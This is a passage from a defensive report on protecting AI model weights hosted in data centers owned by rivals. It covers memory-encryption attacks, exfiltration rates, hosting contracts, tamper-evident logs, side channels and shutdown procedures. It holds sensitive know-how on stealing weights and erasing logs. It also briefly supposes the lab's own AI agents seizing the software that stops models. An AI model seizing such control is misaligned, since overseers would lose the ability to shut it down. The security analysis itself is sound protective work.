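Tamper-evident seals would at least show that someone had opened a server. But with about a hundred interruptions a day at Colossus 1, many seals would be broken for legitimate repairs. The lab could remove every opened server from its list until one of its own employees had looked inside. Even if every interruption led to a repair and each inspection took ten minutes, the inspections would take about 17 hours a day, enough work for two or three people. Their pay would be trivial compared with a rent of $3.1 billion a month. The inspectors would also have to examine servers on delivery, because someone could plant a device in a server before it reached the building.

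The lab could place its own cameras in the aisles and its own guards at the cages around its racks. The host would still control the building's power and doors, so the lab should store the video off-site and treat any camera outage as possible tampering. A technician would then find it hard to install an interposer without leaving some trace. But the lab needs the host's permission for all of this, and a host that plans to steal the weights has a strong reason to refuse.

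### Waiting for better memory encryption

Stronger encryption would remove the need for some of these precautions. Intel's original SGX for personal computers changed the ciphertext every time the processor wrote to memory, even if the data stayed the same, but it could protect at most 512 megabytes. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, Intel switched to the deterministic method, which needs less extra storage and memory traffic. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't change the method on existing processors with an update.

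Intel's TDX has a stronger integrity mode, which attaches a cryptographic code to data so that the processor can detect changes. This mode stops a DDRop attack in which the host switches a tenant's virtual machine into debugging mode and reads its memory. Even in this mode, the researchers could give their own virtual machine the digest of a trusted one, and the processor then signed the false report. In principle, a host could use such a report to obtain the key to the weights.

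Putting the memory in the same package as the processor would also make the traffic harder to reach, though De Meulemeester and Wilke note that this limits how much memory there can be. GPUs already have such memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says the H100 doesn't encrypt it and the newer B100 does, which may explain why sources disagree about whether GPU memory is encrypted. Gu and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's threat model excludes opening the package to probe that memory. A thief would have little reason to try while the key is easier to get through the CPU's memory.

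### How fast the weights can leave

A lab can also limit how quickly data leaves its machines, as Anthropic does. Over a connection of 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) a second, a thief could send out a terabyte of weights in 80 seconds, before anyone had read an alert. At 10 megabytes a second, the same transfer would take about 28 hours, which would give the security team a day to notice it.

Such limits suit inference because text takes up little space. Suppose a server produces 10,000 tokens a second at about five bytes each, or 50 kilobytes. A limit of 10 megabytes a second would then cover 200 servers. A site as large as Colossus 1 is harder to protect. If its 220,000 GPUs sat in servers of eight, the 27,500 servers would together need about 1.4 gigabytes a second, and at that rate a thief could copy out a terabyte in 12 minutes. A separate limit for each server would help, but a thief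 who controlled a thousand servers could send a different piece of the model from each and finish in under six hours. The lab therefore has to monitor the site's total outgoing traffic as well as each server's.

A lab that rents its network can enforce a limit in its own software, which restrains its employees and any hacker who breaks into its systems. But the host owns the cables and switches, so it can bypass that software by copying a drive or connecting another cable. The lab could install its own equipment between its racks and the host's network, but it would again need the host's permission, along with seals and cameras to ensure that nobody bypassed the equipment.

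If the encrypted weights are already on the host's disks, the host needs only the 32-byte key to read them, and no limit on outbound data would stop a key that small from getting out. The lab could instead keep the encrypted weights in its own storage and send a copy each time a server starts, over a connection whose temporary keys both ends delete afterwards. The lab would then enforce the limit at its own end, where the host can't change it. If the host forged an attestation report to request an extra copy, the lab could see that it was sending more copies than there were servers to load them.

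This wouldn't stop the host from tampering with a server meant to receive the weights. It would also slow the lab down, since sending a thousand copies over a single 100-gigabit connection takes about 22 hours.

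## What a contract can forbid, and what it can enforce

A lab can use its rental contract to get permission for its own inspectors, cameras and network equipment, and to forbid the host from looking at its data. Hosts seldom publish such contracts, but CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs and develops no frontier models, filed two with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2025.

OpenAI signed CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* in May 2025 and rents bare-metal machines under it. Meta signed a different version in December 2023, for a wider range of services in which CoreWeave runs more of the software. Because the agreements differ in date and product, comparing them doesn't show which company bargained harder. OpenAI did have a lot to bargain with. Fortune reported that it had agreed to pay CoreWeave nearly $12 billion over five years, and later up to $4 billion more.

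CoreWeave blacked out parts of both contracts before filing them, including every liability cap, most deadlines and the names of the subcontractors OpenAI had approved. The biggest gap is the security exhibits, which contain the detailed security rules. The filed copies give only their titles, so outsiders can't tell whether CoreWeave must vet its technicians or send two people to every repair. The closest public substitute is CoreWeave's *Security & Compliance* page, which describes unmarked buildings guarded at all hours, where visitors show photo identification and sign in and out. The page covers current practice and isn't specific to either customer.

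### What OpenAI and Meta obtained

| Subject | OpenAI, 2025 | Meta, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Host's access to data | Only to comply with the law or a binding official demand | Also to provide the services; another clause mentions security problems, technical faults and support requests |
| Statistics on the customer's use | Only for running the service | Any internal business purpose, if they don't identify Meta |
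| Security standard | The exhibit, industry standards, and at least the care CoreWeave takes with its own data | The exhibit and industry practice, with encryption in storage and transit |
| Customer's tests of the host's systems | Allowed | No such right |
| Audit | No clause in the main text | No clause in the main text |
| Deletion | "Zero retention", as the exhibit defines it | At Meta's request when the contract ends, after a recovery period |
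| Subcontractors | OpenAI approves them for core work, except CoreWeave's affiliates | Meta approves all of them |
| Liability for stolen data | No cap for willful misconduct, gross negligence or breach of confidentiality; a cap for breach of the security standards | A cap for breach of the data and security sections |

The difference in access matters most for model weights. OpenAI's contract protects any file that OpenAI stores or creates on the machines, and CoreWeave may not "access, intercept, use, share or disclose" it, even for maintenance. Meta's contract lets CoreWeave use Meta's data "as necessary to provide the Services". A host that runs part of the software sometimes needs this exception to fix a fault, but a bare-metal host rarely does. The exception also gives a dishonest technician an excuse. The engineers who misused their access at Twitter and Google had it because their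 job was to fix things. Under Meta's terms, the two companies could argue over whether a particular look at the data was necessary, while under OpenAI's, CoreWeave would be in breach unless it could point to a legal demand.

OpenAI also restricted what CoreWeave may learn without reading OpenAI's files. CoreWeave may not reverse-engineer anything in OpenAI's environment or try to derive its "underlying algorithms". It may collect statistics such as uptime, error rates and capacity in use, but not in enough detail to reveal OpenAI's data or other confidential information. These limits address the risk that a host learns about a model from how heavily the lab uses the host's machines, though CoreWeave could still tell roughly when a large training run began from capacity figures alone. Meta accepted much looser terms, under which CoreWeave owns the statistics and may use them internally as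 it likes.

If a government demands data, CoreWeave must warn OpenAI in writing before handing anything over, comply only if legally advised that it must, and help OpenAI seek a protective order. Meta gets notice if the law allows, so that Meta can seek an order itself. A court can override either arrangement by ordering CoreWeave to keep the demand secret. A lab has better protection if the host holds only encrypted files and never receives the key, because the host has nothing readable to surrender.

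### Security, testing and audit

The standards named in OpenAI's contract are SOC 2 and ISO, which auditors use to check how companies handle ordinary business data. They weren't written to stop the state hackers at the top of RAND's scale. OpenAI therefore needs a way to get stricter security later, for instance if a new model proves more dangerous than expected. Its contract treats a request for stricter security as a request for a new feature, which CoreWeave must supply unless this is technologically or commercially impracticable. OpenAI pays the cost plus a margin, and the two still have to agree on an order. Meta can make the same request, but CoreWeave may decline it.

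The most unusual right OpenAI gained is to "probe, scan, penetrate, or test the vulnerability" of CoreWeave's systems, as long as it takes reasonable care not to cause a real security incident. These systems include equipment, hardware and infrastructure, so OpenAI could try to break into a management controller. It is less clear whether it could test physical security by sending someone through a side door at night. A lab that wants to stage break-ins or search a host's premises for hidden devices should write those rights explicitly into the contract.

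OpenAI must give CoreWeave the results of its tests, which then become CoreWeave's confidential information. If OpenAI wrote the specifications for the part it tested, both companies must keep the results confidential. So OpenAI could discover that a rented site was insecure and be unable to mention it in a public report, unless a law or a court required disclosure. The contract's terms are also confidential, and CoreWeave needed OpenAI's consent to file them. A lab that wants outsiders to trust its security should negotiate the right to publish at least a summary of its tests.

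Neither contract has an audit clause in its main text, though the missing exhibits might. Both customers can ask CoreWeave about its security practices. If CoreWeave doesn't reasonably cooperate, or if Meta reasonably concludes that CoreWeave has broken the contract, Meta may limit or end CoreWeave's access to Meta's data. The main text of OpenAI's contract has no equivalent. Meta's remedy would be hard to apply fully, because the data sits on CoreWeave's machines. Meta could cancel an administrator's password, but technicians with cabinet keys would still have physical access to the machines.

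### Subcontractors, new owners and leftover copies

Meta negotiated better terms on subcontractors than OpenAI did. CoreWeave can't subcontract any part of the service without Meta's approval, and every subcontractor must accept CoreWeave's obligations. CoreWeave needs OpenAI's approval only for subcontracted work that materially affects the service, and it needs no approval to use a company in its own group. That exemption does little harm with CoreWeave, but it would be a serious flaw in a contract with SpaceX, whose group includes the developers of Grok. OpenAI did get CoreWeave to accept the same responsibility for its subcontractors' actions as for its own.

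Meta can also leave its contract if a direct competitor buys CoreWeave. OpenAI has some say over a change of control at CoreWeave, but CoreWeave blacked out the sentence that probably explains it. Either right helps a lab whose host may later become a rival. Anthropic would have gained little from such a clause because SpaceX was already a competitor when they signed.

Neither contract's main text requires CoreWeave to prove that it has deleted a customer's data. CoreWeave may keep Meta's data for a recovery period of undisclosed length after the contract ends. This lets Meta retrieve anything it forgot to save, but it also means that copies of a model could stay with CoreWeave during that time. OpenAI's zero-retention rule sounds stricter, but its details are in the missing exhibit. A lab can avoid relying on the host to delete its weights by keeping them encrypted on disk and destroying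 its own key when it leaves, provided that the host never obtained a copy of the key.

### Who pays if someone steals the weights

If a CoreWeave employee copied Meta's weights, Meta could sue for breach of the contract's data and security sections, but its damages would be capped. The contract has no cap for breaches of confidentiality, and it counts Meta's data as confidential information. However, the two companies agreed that a breach of the data or security section "shall not constitute a breach" of the confidentiality section. Meta also gave up claims for lost profits, which might be most of its loss if a model were stolen. CoreWeave blacked out one sentence among these clauses, and that sentence may change the result.

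New York law governs both contracts, and New York courts generally won't enforce a liability cap to protect a company that caused the harm intentionally or through gross negligence. Meta might therefore recover more than the cap if CoreWeave's managers had ordered the theft, but this would be harder if a technician had acted alone.

OpenAI is in a better position. Its contract removes the cap for willful misconduct, gross negligence and breach of confidentiality, and lets it claim lost revenue in those cases. But if CoreWeave merely fails to meet the security standards, a cap applies. After a theft by a lone technician, the two companies would dispute whether it was a breach of confidentiality or a lapse in security, and billions of dollars could depend on the outcome. OpenAI would also have to show that CoreWeave's breach of the standards caused the theft, because the contract otherwise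 makes OpenAI responsible for securing its own data.

CoreWeave must also cover claims that outsiders bring against OpenAI because of CoreWeave's failures, such as a lawsuit by users whose conversations leaked. Meta has this protection only for disputes over intellectual property and other parties' contractual rights. Another contract that CoreWeave filed covers the customer for any security incident, except to the extent that the customer caused it, so that customer wouldn't have to prove that CoreWeave had broken a standard.

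### The terms that ordinary customers get

Few customers can negotiate any of this. CoreWeave's ordinary customers accept its standard terms by opening an account. The June 2026 version of the standard agreement for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, shows how much a lab has to win in negotiation. AWS promises "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their content. It may access that content when necessary to maintain or provide its services, and it can change the agreement by posting a new version on its website.

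AWS excludes liability for lost profits and for "the value of Your Content", and caps its total liability at what the customer paid for the service in question during the previous twelve months. A lab that lost its weights under these terms would struggle to find a large loss it could claim, so its claim might never reach the cap. Customers of EC2, the main computing service, also waive any right to physically access AWS's servers, which rules out the inspections and seals that would protect a lab against an interposer. Anthropic and OpenAI, which spend billions with Amazon, presumably have their own terms.

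The standard terms are better than Meta's contract in one respect. In its separate service terms, AWS promises not to use a customer's content, or usage data identified with the customer's account, "to compete with your products and services". Amazon's retail employees had used data about independent sellers to compete with them. A lab that rents from a rival should ask for at least this promise.

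### Amazon's statement about Nitro

In most clauses on access, the host promises that its staff won't read the data, though they could. But the same service terms also state that AWS's Nitro servers have "no technical means or APIs available to AWS personnel" for reading or copying customers' content (an API is the set of commands that a system accepts). AWS (2023) announced this clause in May of that year, in *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge*.

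AWS built the servers to make this true. Nitro moves most of the hypervisor's work, such as handling storage and network traffic, onto separate cards that AWS designs. A security chip checks the firmware when the machine starts and blocks unauthorized changes to it. The small hypervisor that remains divides up the processor and memory and, unlike an ordinary one, has no administrator login.

An AWS engineer servicing a machine can therefore use only a short list of administrative commands. The engineer first gets a short-lived digital token that works only for particular machines and commands. The server checks the token before acting, and AWS logs every request, including those it refuses. None of the commands returns a customer's data, and no emergency procedure bypasses the restrictions. The tradeoff is that engineers can't investigate a rare fault on the machine where it occurs and have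 to reproduce it with the customer on separate test hardware, according to AWS's description of the design.

AWS hired the consultancy NCC Group to check its claims. Redford and Kuan (2023) examined seven of them in *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, the German edition of NCC Group's report, and concluded that the design fully supported all seven. The claims, which Liguori lists in English in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, include that no employee can log in to a server, that no administrative command can reach customers' content, and that the servers run only software AWS has tested and signed.

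The reviewers reached this conclusion by interviewing Nitro's engineers, including the lead developer, and reading internal documents on an AWS system. They didn't test a server or check how AWS had built particular components, and they gave no assurance that the real machines match the design. Their review also excluded the code of the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards and the physical security of the data centers. It is good evidence that AWS set out to keep its administrators away from customers' data and found a sensible way to do it, but it doesn't show whether the system would stop a technician with an interposer.

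Even so, a lab should prefer a clause like this to a promise of good conduct. If a host promises not to look at a customer's data, it breaks that promise only when somebody looks, and the lab may never find out. AWS's statement becomes false as soon as a way in exists, even if nobody uses it. A reviewer can therefore look for a breach before anything is stolen, and a single engineer or design document could reveal one. If AWS knew the statement was false, a customer might be able to sue for fraud, and American courts are reluctant to enforce liability caps against fraud claims. AWS could delete the clause by posting new terms, but customers would see the change and could move their most valuable data.

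The statement is less reassuring if the suspected thief is AWS itself. Nitro servers accept only software that AWS has signed, and AWS decides what to sign. One corrupt engineer would struggle to add a program that copies memory, because other people review each change. But a senior executive who wanted such a program, as in Habryka's scenario, could order the reviewers to approve it. The theft would still be riskier than if one administrator could log in, because more people would know about it.

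SpaceX can't copy Amazon's clause without building something like Nitro, but Anthropic could ask it to make narrower statements. For example, SpaceX could state that its employees have no passwords for the management controllers in Anthropic's servers, and that those controllers connect only to a network Anthropic runs. Anthropic's engineers could check both statements in an afternoon and repeat the check every week.

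### When a penalty is large enough to deter

For everything the lab can't check in this way, it has to hope that the host fears the consequences of a breach. A company that compares costs with benefits will be deterred only if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the lab discovers and proves the breach, *F* is what the host would then have to pay, and *G* is what it would gain. Habryka's estimate of whether Microsoft would profit from a theft compared the same quantities.

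Suppose, using invented numbers, that stealing a model would gain the host $5 billion and cost the lab $20 billion. CoreWeave's actual caps are secret, so the cap in the table applies AWS's twelve-month rule to OpenAI's first contract with CoreWeave, which was worth about $2.4 billion a year.

| What the host would pay | Expected penalty at a 10% chance | Expected penalty at a 50% chance | Chance needed to deter |
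|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's full loss, $20 billion | $2 billion | $10 billion | Over 25% |
| A capped sum, $2.4 billion | $0.24 billion | $1.2 billion | None is high enough |
| Three times the lab's loss, $60 billion | $6 billion | $30 billion | Over 8.3% |

When the cap is lower than the gain, the theft is profitable even if the host is certain to be caught. A cap tied to past fees also deters theft least at the start of a contract, when it is lowest. If Anthropic had such a clause with SpaceX and had paid the full $3.1 billion a month for only two months, the cap would be $6.2 billion, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 81 percent to deter theft. After a year the cap would be $37.2 billion, more than the lab's whole loss in this example, so it would no longer limit the damages.

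Raising the chance of detecting a theft is more useful than setting an enormous penalty. At a 1 percent chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $500 billion to deter the theft. Few hosts could pay that, and a court would probably not make them, because American courts generally enforce an agreed sum only if it was a reasonable estimate of the loss. If inspectors, cameras and the right to test raised the chance from 10 to 30 percent, the expected penalty without a cap would rise from $2 billion to $6 billion, which would be enough to deter the theft. OpenAI's right to test CoreWeave's systems may therefore be worth more than a higher liability cap.

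Anthropic could also leave. If SpaceX then needed six months to find other tenants at the same price, it would lose $18.6 billion in rent. With that loss added to $20 billion in damages, a lower chance of detection, about 13 percent, would be enough to deter SpaceX. Anthropic could leave on a strong suspicion but would need proof to win in court, so the threat to leave may deter more than the threat to sue.

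Liability affects careless hosts too. Suppose a rule requiring two people at every repair costs a host $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a theft by a technician from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, and that the lab would detect and prove half of all thefts. With liability capped at $2.4 billion, the rule saves the host an average of $9.6 million a year, which is less than it costs. If the host is liable for the full $20 billion, the rule saves it an average of $80 million a year. Theft by a lone technician is more likely than theft ordered by management, so this may be a lab's best reason to push for a higher cap.

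The technician isn't a party to the contract and won't pay the lab's damages. The fear of being fired or going to prison might stop them, unless a buyer has offered enough to outweigh it.

### Trade-secret law and the copies that remain

A lab has some rights that don't depend on the contract. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, the federal law Hodak cited in his argument with Habryka, lets a company sue over the theft of information that is valuable because it is secret. A court can award the lab's losses, plus any of the thief's gains not already counted in those losses. If the theft was willful and malicious, the court can award up to twice that amount in addition, which would produce the tripled sum in the table. Under the Economic Espionage Act, prosecutors can seek a fine of up to three times the secret's value from a company convicted of stealing it.

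The contract still matters in such a lawsuit, for three reasons. First, the law protects a secret only if its owner took "reasonable measures" to guard it, and a rival host could argue that a lab which left readable weights on the host's machines had not. A strict ban on access helps the lab answer that argument, and encryption helps more. Second, the law permits reverse engineering, so a host that worked out something about a model from its power use or network traffic might not have stolen anything. OpenAI's contract closes much of that gap by forbidding CoreWeave to attempt reverse engineering. Third, the caps in both CoreWeave contracts apply "regardless of the theory of liability", so a host would argue that they also limit a trade-secret claim.

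Winning such a case wouldn't bring the weights back under the lab's control. A court can order a thief to stop using them and delete every copy, and in extreme cases it can have drives seized before the thief knows about the lawsuit. But the court has to know where the copies are, and it may be unable to enforce its orders abroad. If the thief publishes the weights, they stop being a secret, and an order against the thief won't remove them from the computers of anyone who downloaded them.

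A rival could also comply with the order and keep most of the benefit. Suppose it had used a stolen copy of Claude for six months to produce training material for its own model. Deleting the copy wouldn't remove what that model had learned. The court could order the rival to delete its model too, but Anthropic would first have to show that the rival had trained it on the stolen copy's output, and the rival would probably hold the records needed to prove that.

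Damages would compensate the lab, though its safety commitments are mainly meant to protect others. A $20 billion judgment would repay the lab's shareholders, but an unguarded copy of the model would still be in use.

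## Keeping monitoring logs the host cannot alter or withhold

A lab that suspects a theft needs evidence before it can sue the host or write an honest risk report. Much of that evidence is in logs, the running records that computers, doors and cameras produce. At a rented site, the host writes some of these logs and owns the disks that hold many of the others.

### Who writes each record

| Record | What it can reveal | Who writes it | Can the lab keep its own? |
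|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Misuse by users, misbehavior by models | Lab | Yes |
| Safety-filter decisions | What the filters blocked or let through | Lab | Yes |
| Key releases | Which machines received the key to the weights | Whoever runs the key server | Yes, if it runs the server |
| Administrator actions | Logins, changed settings, copied files | Each company, for its own staff | Only for its own staff |
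| Hypervisor events | Virtual machines paused, copied or moved | Host, or the lab if it runs its own hypervisor | Only on bare metal |
| Management-controller events | Restarts, new firmware, remote logins | Host | Only if the host gives it access |
| Network flows | How much data went where | Both | At its own end |
| Doors and cameras | Who came in and which cabinets they opened | Host | Only if the host lets it install its own |

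Customers' conversations are the easiest to record. If the lab receives users' questions on its own servers elsewhere and forwards them to the host's machines, it can log the questions and answers before the host can interfere. The answers would add up to about 120 terabytes a day at the 1.4 gigabytes a second estimated earlier for Colossus 1. Storing a year of them would cost less than $1 million a month at $20 per terabyte per month. When the lab's own staff and AI agents use models inside the data center, their questions and answers may not pass through those outside servers, so the lab has to send those logs out separately.

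Who writes the log of key releases depends on where the key server runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key system to decrypt weights, and compare three places to run it. The host's own key service is the most convenient, but the host then writes the log too. A server on the lab's premises keeps the log out of the host's reach. If the key system runs inside a TEE on the rented machine, the key never leaves protected memory, as RAND's top two security levels require. However, everything a TEE sends out passes through programs that the host runs, so the host could withhold an encrypted log message even though it couldn't read it. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline until a machine needs the weights, so that a request at any other time fails.

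The lab depends on the host for the records most likely to expose a thief on the host's staff (lower half of the table).

### Chaining entries so that changes show

A tamper-evident log is built so that anyone can detect later changes to it. It uses the same trick as the processor that measures a virtual machine, in which each digest depends on the one before:

1. The logging program combines a new entry with the previous entry's digest and calculates a digest of both: *h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, entryₙ).
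2. It stores the new digest beside the entry.
3. At regular intervals it sends the latest digest to a computer the host doesn't control.
4. To check the log, an auditor recalculates the whole chain and compares the result with the digest that was sent away.

Suppose a log records how many gigabytes leave a group of servers each hour. For each new entry, the log computes a digest by multiplying the previous digest by 31, adding the entry, and keeping the last three digits. Real logs use a function such as SHA-256, but this simpler rule shows the principle. At 11:00 someone copies out a model, and that evening they change the 11:00 entry from 950 to 15.

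| Hour | Gigabytes sent | Original digest | Digest after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 10:00 | 14 | 386 | 386 |
| 11:00 | 950, changed to 15 | 916 | 981 |
| 12:00 | 13 | 409 | 424 |

If the thief changes only the entry, it no longer matches its stored digest of 916. If the thief also recalculates that digest and the later ones, the file is consistent again, but it ends in 424 instead of the 409 that the program sent to the lab's office at noon. The thief can't change the lab's copy. With the toy rule, the thief could get back to 409 by also changing the noon entry to 998. But SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible digests, and nobody knows a practical way to find a substitute entry that produces the required one.

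*Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) traces the idea through Haber and Stornetta's 1991 work on time-stamping and a 1999 design by Schneier and Kelsey. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, now uses a version of the idea across the internet.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) adapted it to AI agents, which may take thousands of actions in a single task. Its program groups entries, say a hundred at a time, into a Merkle tree. It hashes the entries' digests in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one digest remains. Only that final digest, 32 bytes long, leaves the site. To prove that an entry was among the hundred, the lab shows it along with the seven other digests needed to recalculate the final one. Each entry also has its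 own encryption key, so a lab could let a regulator read three entries out of a thousand without exposing the rest.

In tests on simulated agents, the full system added about 48 microseconds per event and detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry. Perfect detection is expected, because it follows from the mathematics if the programmers made no mistakes. The short delay is more informative, because it means a lab has little reason to leave its logs unprotected.

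### Where to send the digests

The interval between digests matters because a thief can still rewrite anything logged since the last one. With hourly digests, a technician might have 59 minutes to erase the record of a visit. Sending a digest every minute costs almost nothing if it goes to the lab's own office.

A copy in the lab's office is enough to convince the lab, but SpaceX could reply that Anthropic had altered its own copy. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore post their digests to a public blockchain, a shared record that no single company controls. They measured a price of $2.30 for 1,000 postings, so posting once a minute would cost about $3.30 a day. They concede that a time-stamping service or a shared log may be simpler if both sides agree on someone to trust. A lab and its host can name a neutral party in the contract they are already negotiating, so they probably don't need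 the blockchain.

The host's own records could work in the same way. *Accountability of Things* (2023) describes a design in which a device sends the digest of each log entry to a separate notary, which publishes a combined digest for each period, such as an hour. If the door locks and management controllers at Colossus did this, SpaceX could keep its employees' movements private but could not rewrite the records after a theft. Each entry would need a random number mixed in before hashing, or someone could guess a badge number and time, hash the guess, and check whether it matched the digest.

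Digests don't preserve the log entries. A host could faithfully send digests for a year and then refuse to hand over the log, or report that a disk had failed. The lab should therefore keep full copies of every log it can write, somewhere the host can't reach. For the host's logs, the lab depends on the rights it has negotiated.

### How Nickolas Sharp covered his tracks

The theft at the network equipment maker Ubiquiti shows how easily someone with the right permissions can make logs disappear. Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer there and administered the company's AWS account, according to *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data*, a 2021 statement by the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. The office doesn't name the company, but The Record's *Former Ubiquiti employee charged with hacking and extorting company* does.

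In December 2020, Sharp downloaded gigabytes of Ubiquiti's confidential data. The same office said in *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* (2023) that he changed how long the company kept its logs and renamed session files to make coworkers seem responsible. Court documents quoted by Slashdot say that he put "one-day lifecycle retention policies" on certain AWS logs, a setting that makes the storage system delete files automatically after a day. AWS's *Data Destruction* warns that someone with permission to change this kind of setting can use it to delete everything in a storage area after a day, even if other rules stop them from deleting individual files.

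In January 2021 Ubiquiti put Sharp on the team responding to the theft. While on that team, he sent the company an anonymous demand for 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million. Ubiquiti refused, and he published some of the files. After the FBI searched his home in March, he posed as a whistleblower and told reporters that an unknown hacker had taken over the company's AWS accounts. The share price fell about 20 percent. He pleaded guilty in 2023 and was sentenced to six years in prison.

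Investigators identified him largely through evidence he couldn't erase. He had hidden his location with a VPN, a service that routes traffic through other computers, but an internet outage at his home briefly exposed his real IP address. Investigators also traced the VPN subscription to his PayPal account.

Sharp worked for Ubiquiti, an AWS customer, so the case mainly shows the risk from a lab's own administrators. But a host's storage administrators can do at least as much damage to logs on the host's disks. A chain with its digests stored elsewhere would have shown that Ubiquiti's entries were missing. To restore them, Ubiquiti would have needed a full copy in an account Sharp didn't administer.

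His place on the response team matters just as much for Colossus. If Anthropic and SpaceX investigated a theft together, SpaceX would naturally assign the administrators who know the machines best, and one of them might be the thief. Anthropic's investigators should therefore work from copies of the logs that nobody on the team could have changed.

### Events that never reach the log

Sharp deleted entries that had existed for up to a day, but a hash chain can't help if nobody recorded the event, and Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. An interposer reading memory traffic creates no log entry, and neither does a technician who opens a cabinet with a broken sensor. A chain also preserves false entries. Hashing Google's door records, for example, wouldn't have revealed that a colleague had scanned Linwei Ding's badge for him. Once an attacker controls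 the machine that writes the log, the lab can trust only the entries written before then.

Gaps in the logs are easier to notice if each logging program numbers its entries and writes one every minute, even when nothing happens. The lab can also compare records written by different people. If a server at Colossus stops sending logs for 40 minutes, SpaceX's repair log should list a fault and its door log should show a technician arriving. If there was no repair, or if someone opened a cabinet when no fault was recorded, the lab would have reason to inspect the server before giving it the key to the weights again. A program could compare the records and send only the mismatches to the lab's staff.

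Comparing logs from different systems works well against a lone technician, who would have to falsify several of them, but poorly against SpaceX's management, which could make all of the company's records match. Only the lab's own cameras and sensors could then show that the records were false.

### What a rival can learn from logs and traffic

Good logs also carry a risk. If SpaceX could read Anthropic's logs, it would see what Claude's customers ask and which dangerous requests get past the filters. Encrypting the logs on disk isn't enough if the host can read the machines' memory. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also points out that a new version of an AI service can accidentally start recording sensitive data, and that outside researchers have no way to detect this. A lab on a rival's machines should take particular care to check its debugging logs and crash reports for users' text.

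Even perfect encryption leaves the size and timing of messages visible. An encrypted message is as long as the original plus a small constant, and chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model produces it. The sizes of these pieces and the pauses between them therefore depend on what the model is writing.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much an eavesdropper could learn from this. They asked 28 models about the legality of money laundering in 100 wordings, mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions, and recorded the encrypted traffic. Then they trained classifiers to recognize the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing alone. For 17 of the models, they projected that an observer could pick out 5 to 20 percent of such conversations with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on the topic. They had too few unrelated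 questions to test that ratio directly, so a real observer should expect some false alarms. Google's and Amazon's models leaked less, possibly because they send more text at a time.

The researchers had in mind an attacker such as an internet provider or a government. A host sees all the traffic entering its building but may know less than they would about who is asking. If the lab forwards everyone's questions from its own servers over shared encrypted connections, the host sees only those servers' addresses and a mixture of many answers. The lab can also send text in larger batches, add random padding or inject fake packets. McDonald and Bar Or found that each of these three measures helped but none stopped the attack completely.

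A rival would probably care more about the lab's methods than about its users' questions, and it has more to go on there.

| What the host can see | What it might infer | What the lab can do |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the encrypted model file | Roughly how many weights the model has | Pad the file |
| Power use | When a training run starts, stalls or ends | Run filler work, at great expense |
| Traffic between servers | How the lab divides a model among machines | Send dummy traffic, which slows the work |
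| Uneven speed of answers | Techniques the lab uses to speed up inference | Send text at a steady pace |
| New files followed by many restarts | That a new model is about to launch | Restart servers on a fixed schedule |
| Volume of log messages | How often the filters block something | Send logs at a constant rate |

The speed of a model's answers can reveal that it uses speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few pieces of text and the large one checks them. Easy passages come out faster than hard ones. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work by Carlini and Nasr, who used these differences in speed to learn about users' prompts. A competitor's engineers could study the same differences to estimate how well the drafting works.

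Confidential computing may not close every such gap. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of the technique for AI agents, warns that an attacker might observe the regular sequence in which a model reads memory while producing text, even when the model runs in a TEE. Researchers haven't systematically studied how much this would reveal.

A contract can forbid the host to use what it observes, as OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave does. But SpaceX has to measure power to run the building, so its engineers will see when Anthropic's machines are busy, and no log would record what they conclude from that.

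## Can the lab still stop its own models and pause its own work?

If a lab learns from its logs that a model is misbehaving or may have been stolen, it may need to take the model out of service, destroy the copies on the host's machines, or delay the next model's training and release. It can usually take a model out of service within minutes, and it can delay the next one without anyone's permission. But it can't be sure of destroying every copy in a building someone else owns.

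### Taking a model out of service

A lab can shut down a model in four steps:

1. Its own servers, which receive users' questions, stop forwarding them to the rented machines.
2. It cancels the passwords and access keys of employees and AI agents that use the model from inside the data center.
3. It orders each rented server to end the programs that run the model.
4. It checks the servers' confirmations against its own list and looks for any that haven't replied.

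The first step ends public use even without the host's help. The later steps depend on the host's network, and the host could block an order from reaching a server. The lab can therefore make each server request fresh permission every five minutes, say, and shut the model down if none arrives. Blocking the connection would then stop the model, but so would any network fault longer than five minutes.

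The host can't reverse the shutdown just by restarting a server, because the server would have to request the key to the weights from the lab again. To reverse it, the host would need its own copy of the weights or the key.

The host's control of the building can also help the lab. If hackers or the lab's own AI agents took over the software that starts and stops models, the lab's orders might have no effect, but a technician could still cut the power. OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave allows suspension at OpenAI's request, under security rules that CoreWeave didn't file. A lab that negotiates this right should rehearse using it, including at night, when fewer technicians are on duty.

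### Why withdrawing a key doesn't erase the weights

A server needs the key only when it loads the model, which involves decrypting the weights and putting them in the GPUs' memory. If the lab withdraws the key, a server that tries to load the model afterwards can't decrypt the weights, but one that has already loaded it still has readable weights and can use them until somebody ends the program or cuts the power. The key may also remain in that server's memory. Anyone who extracts it can decrypt the file later, even if the lab has deleted its own copy.

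To destroy the copies, the lab therefore has to do more than withdraw the key:

1. The key server stops releasing the key, so that no more servers can load the model.
2. Each running server ends the model's programs and overwrites its memory, including any copy of the key.
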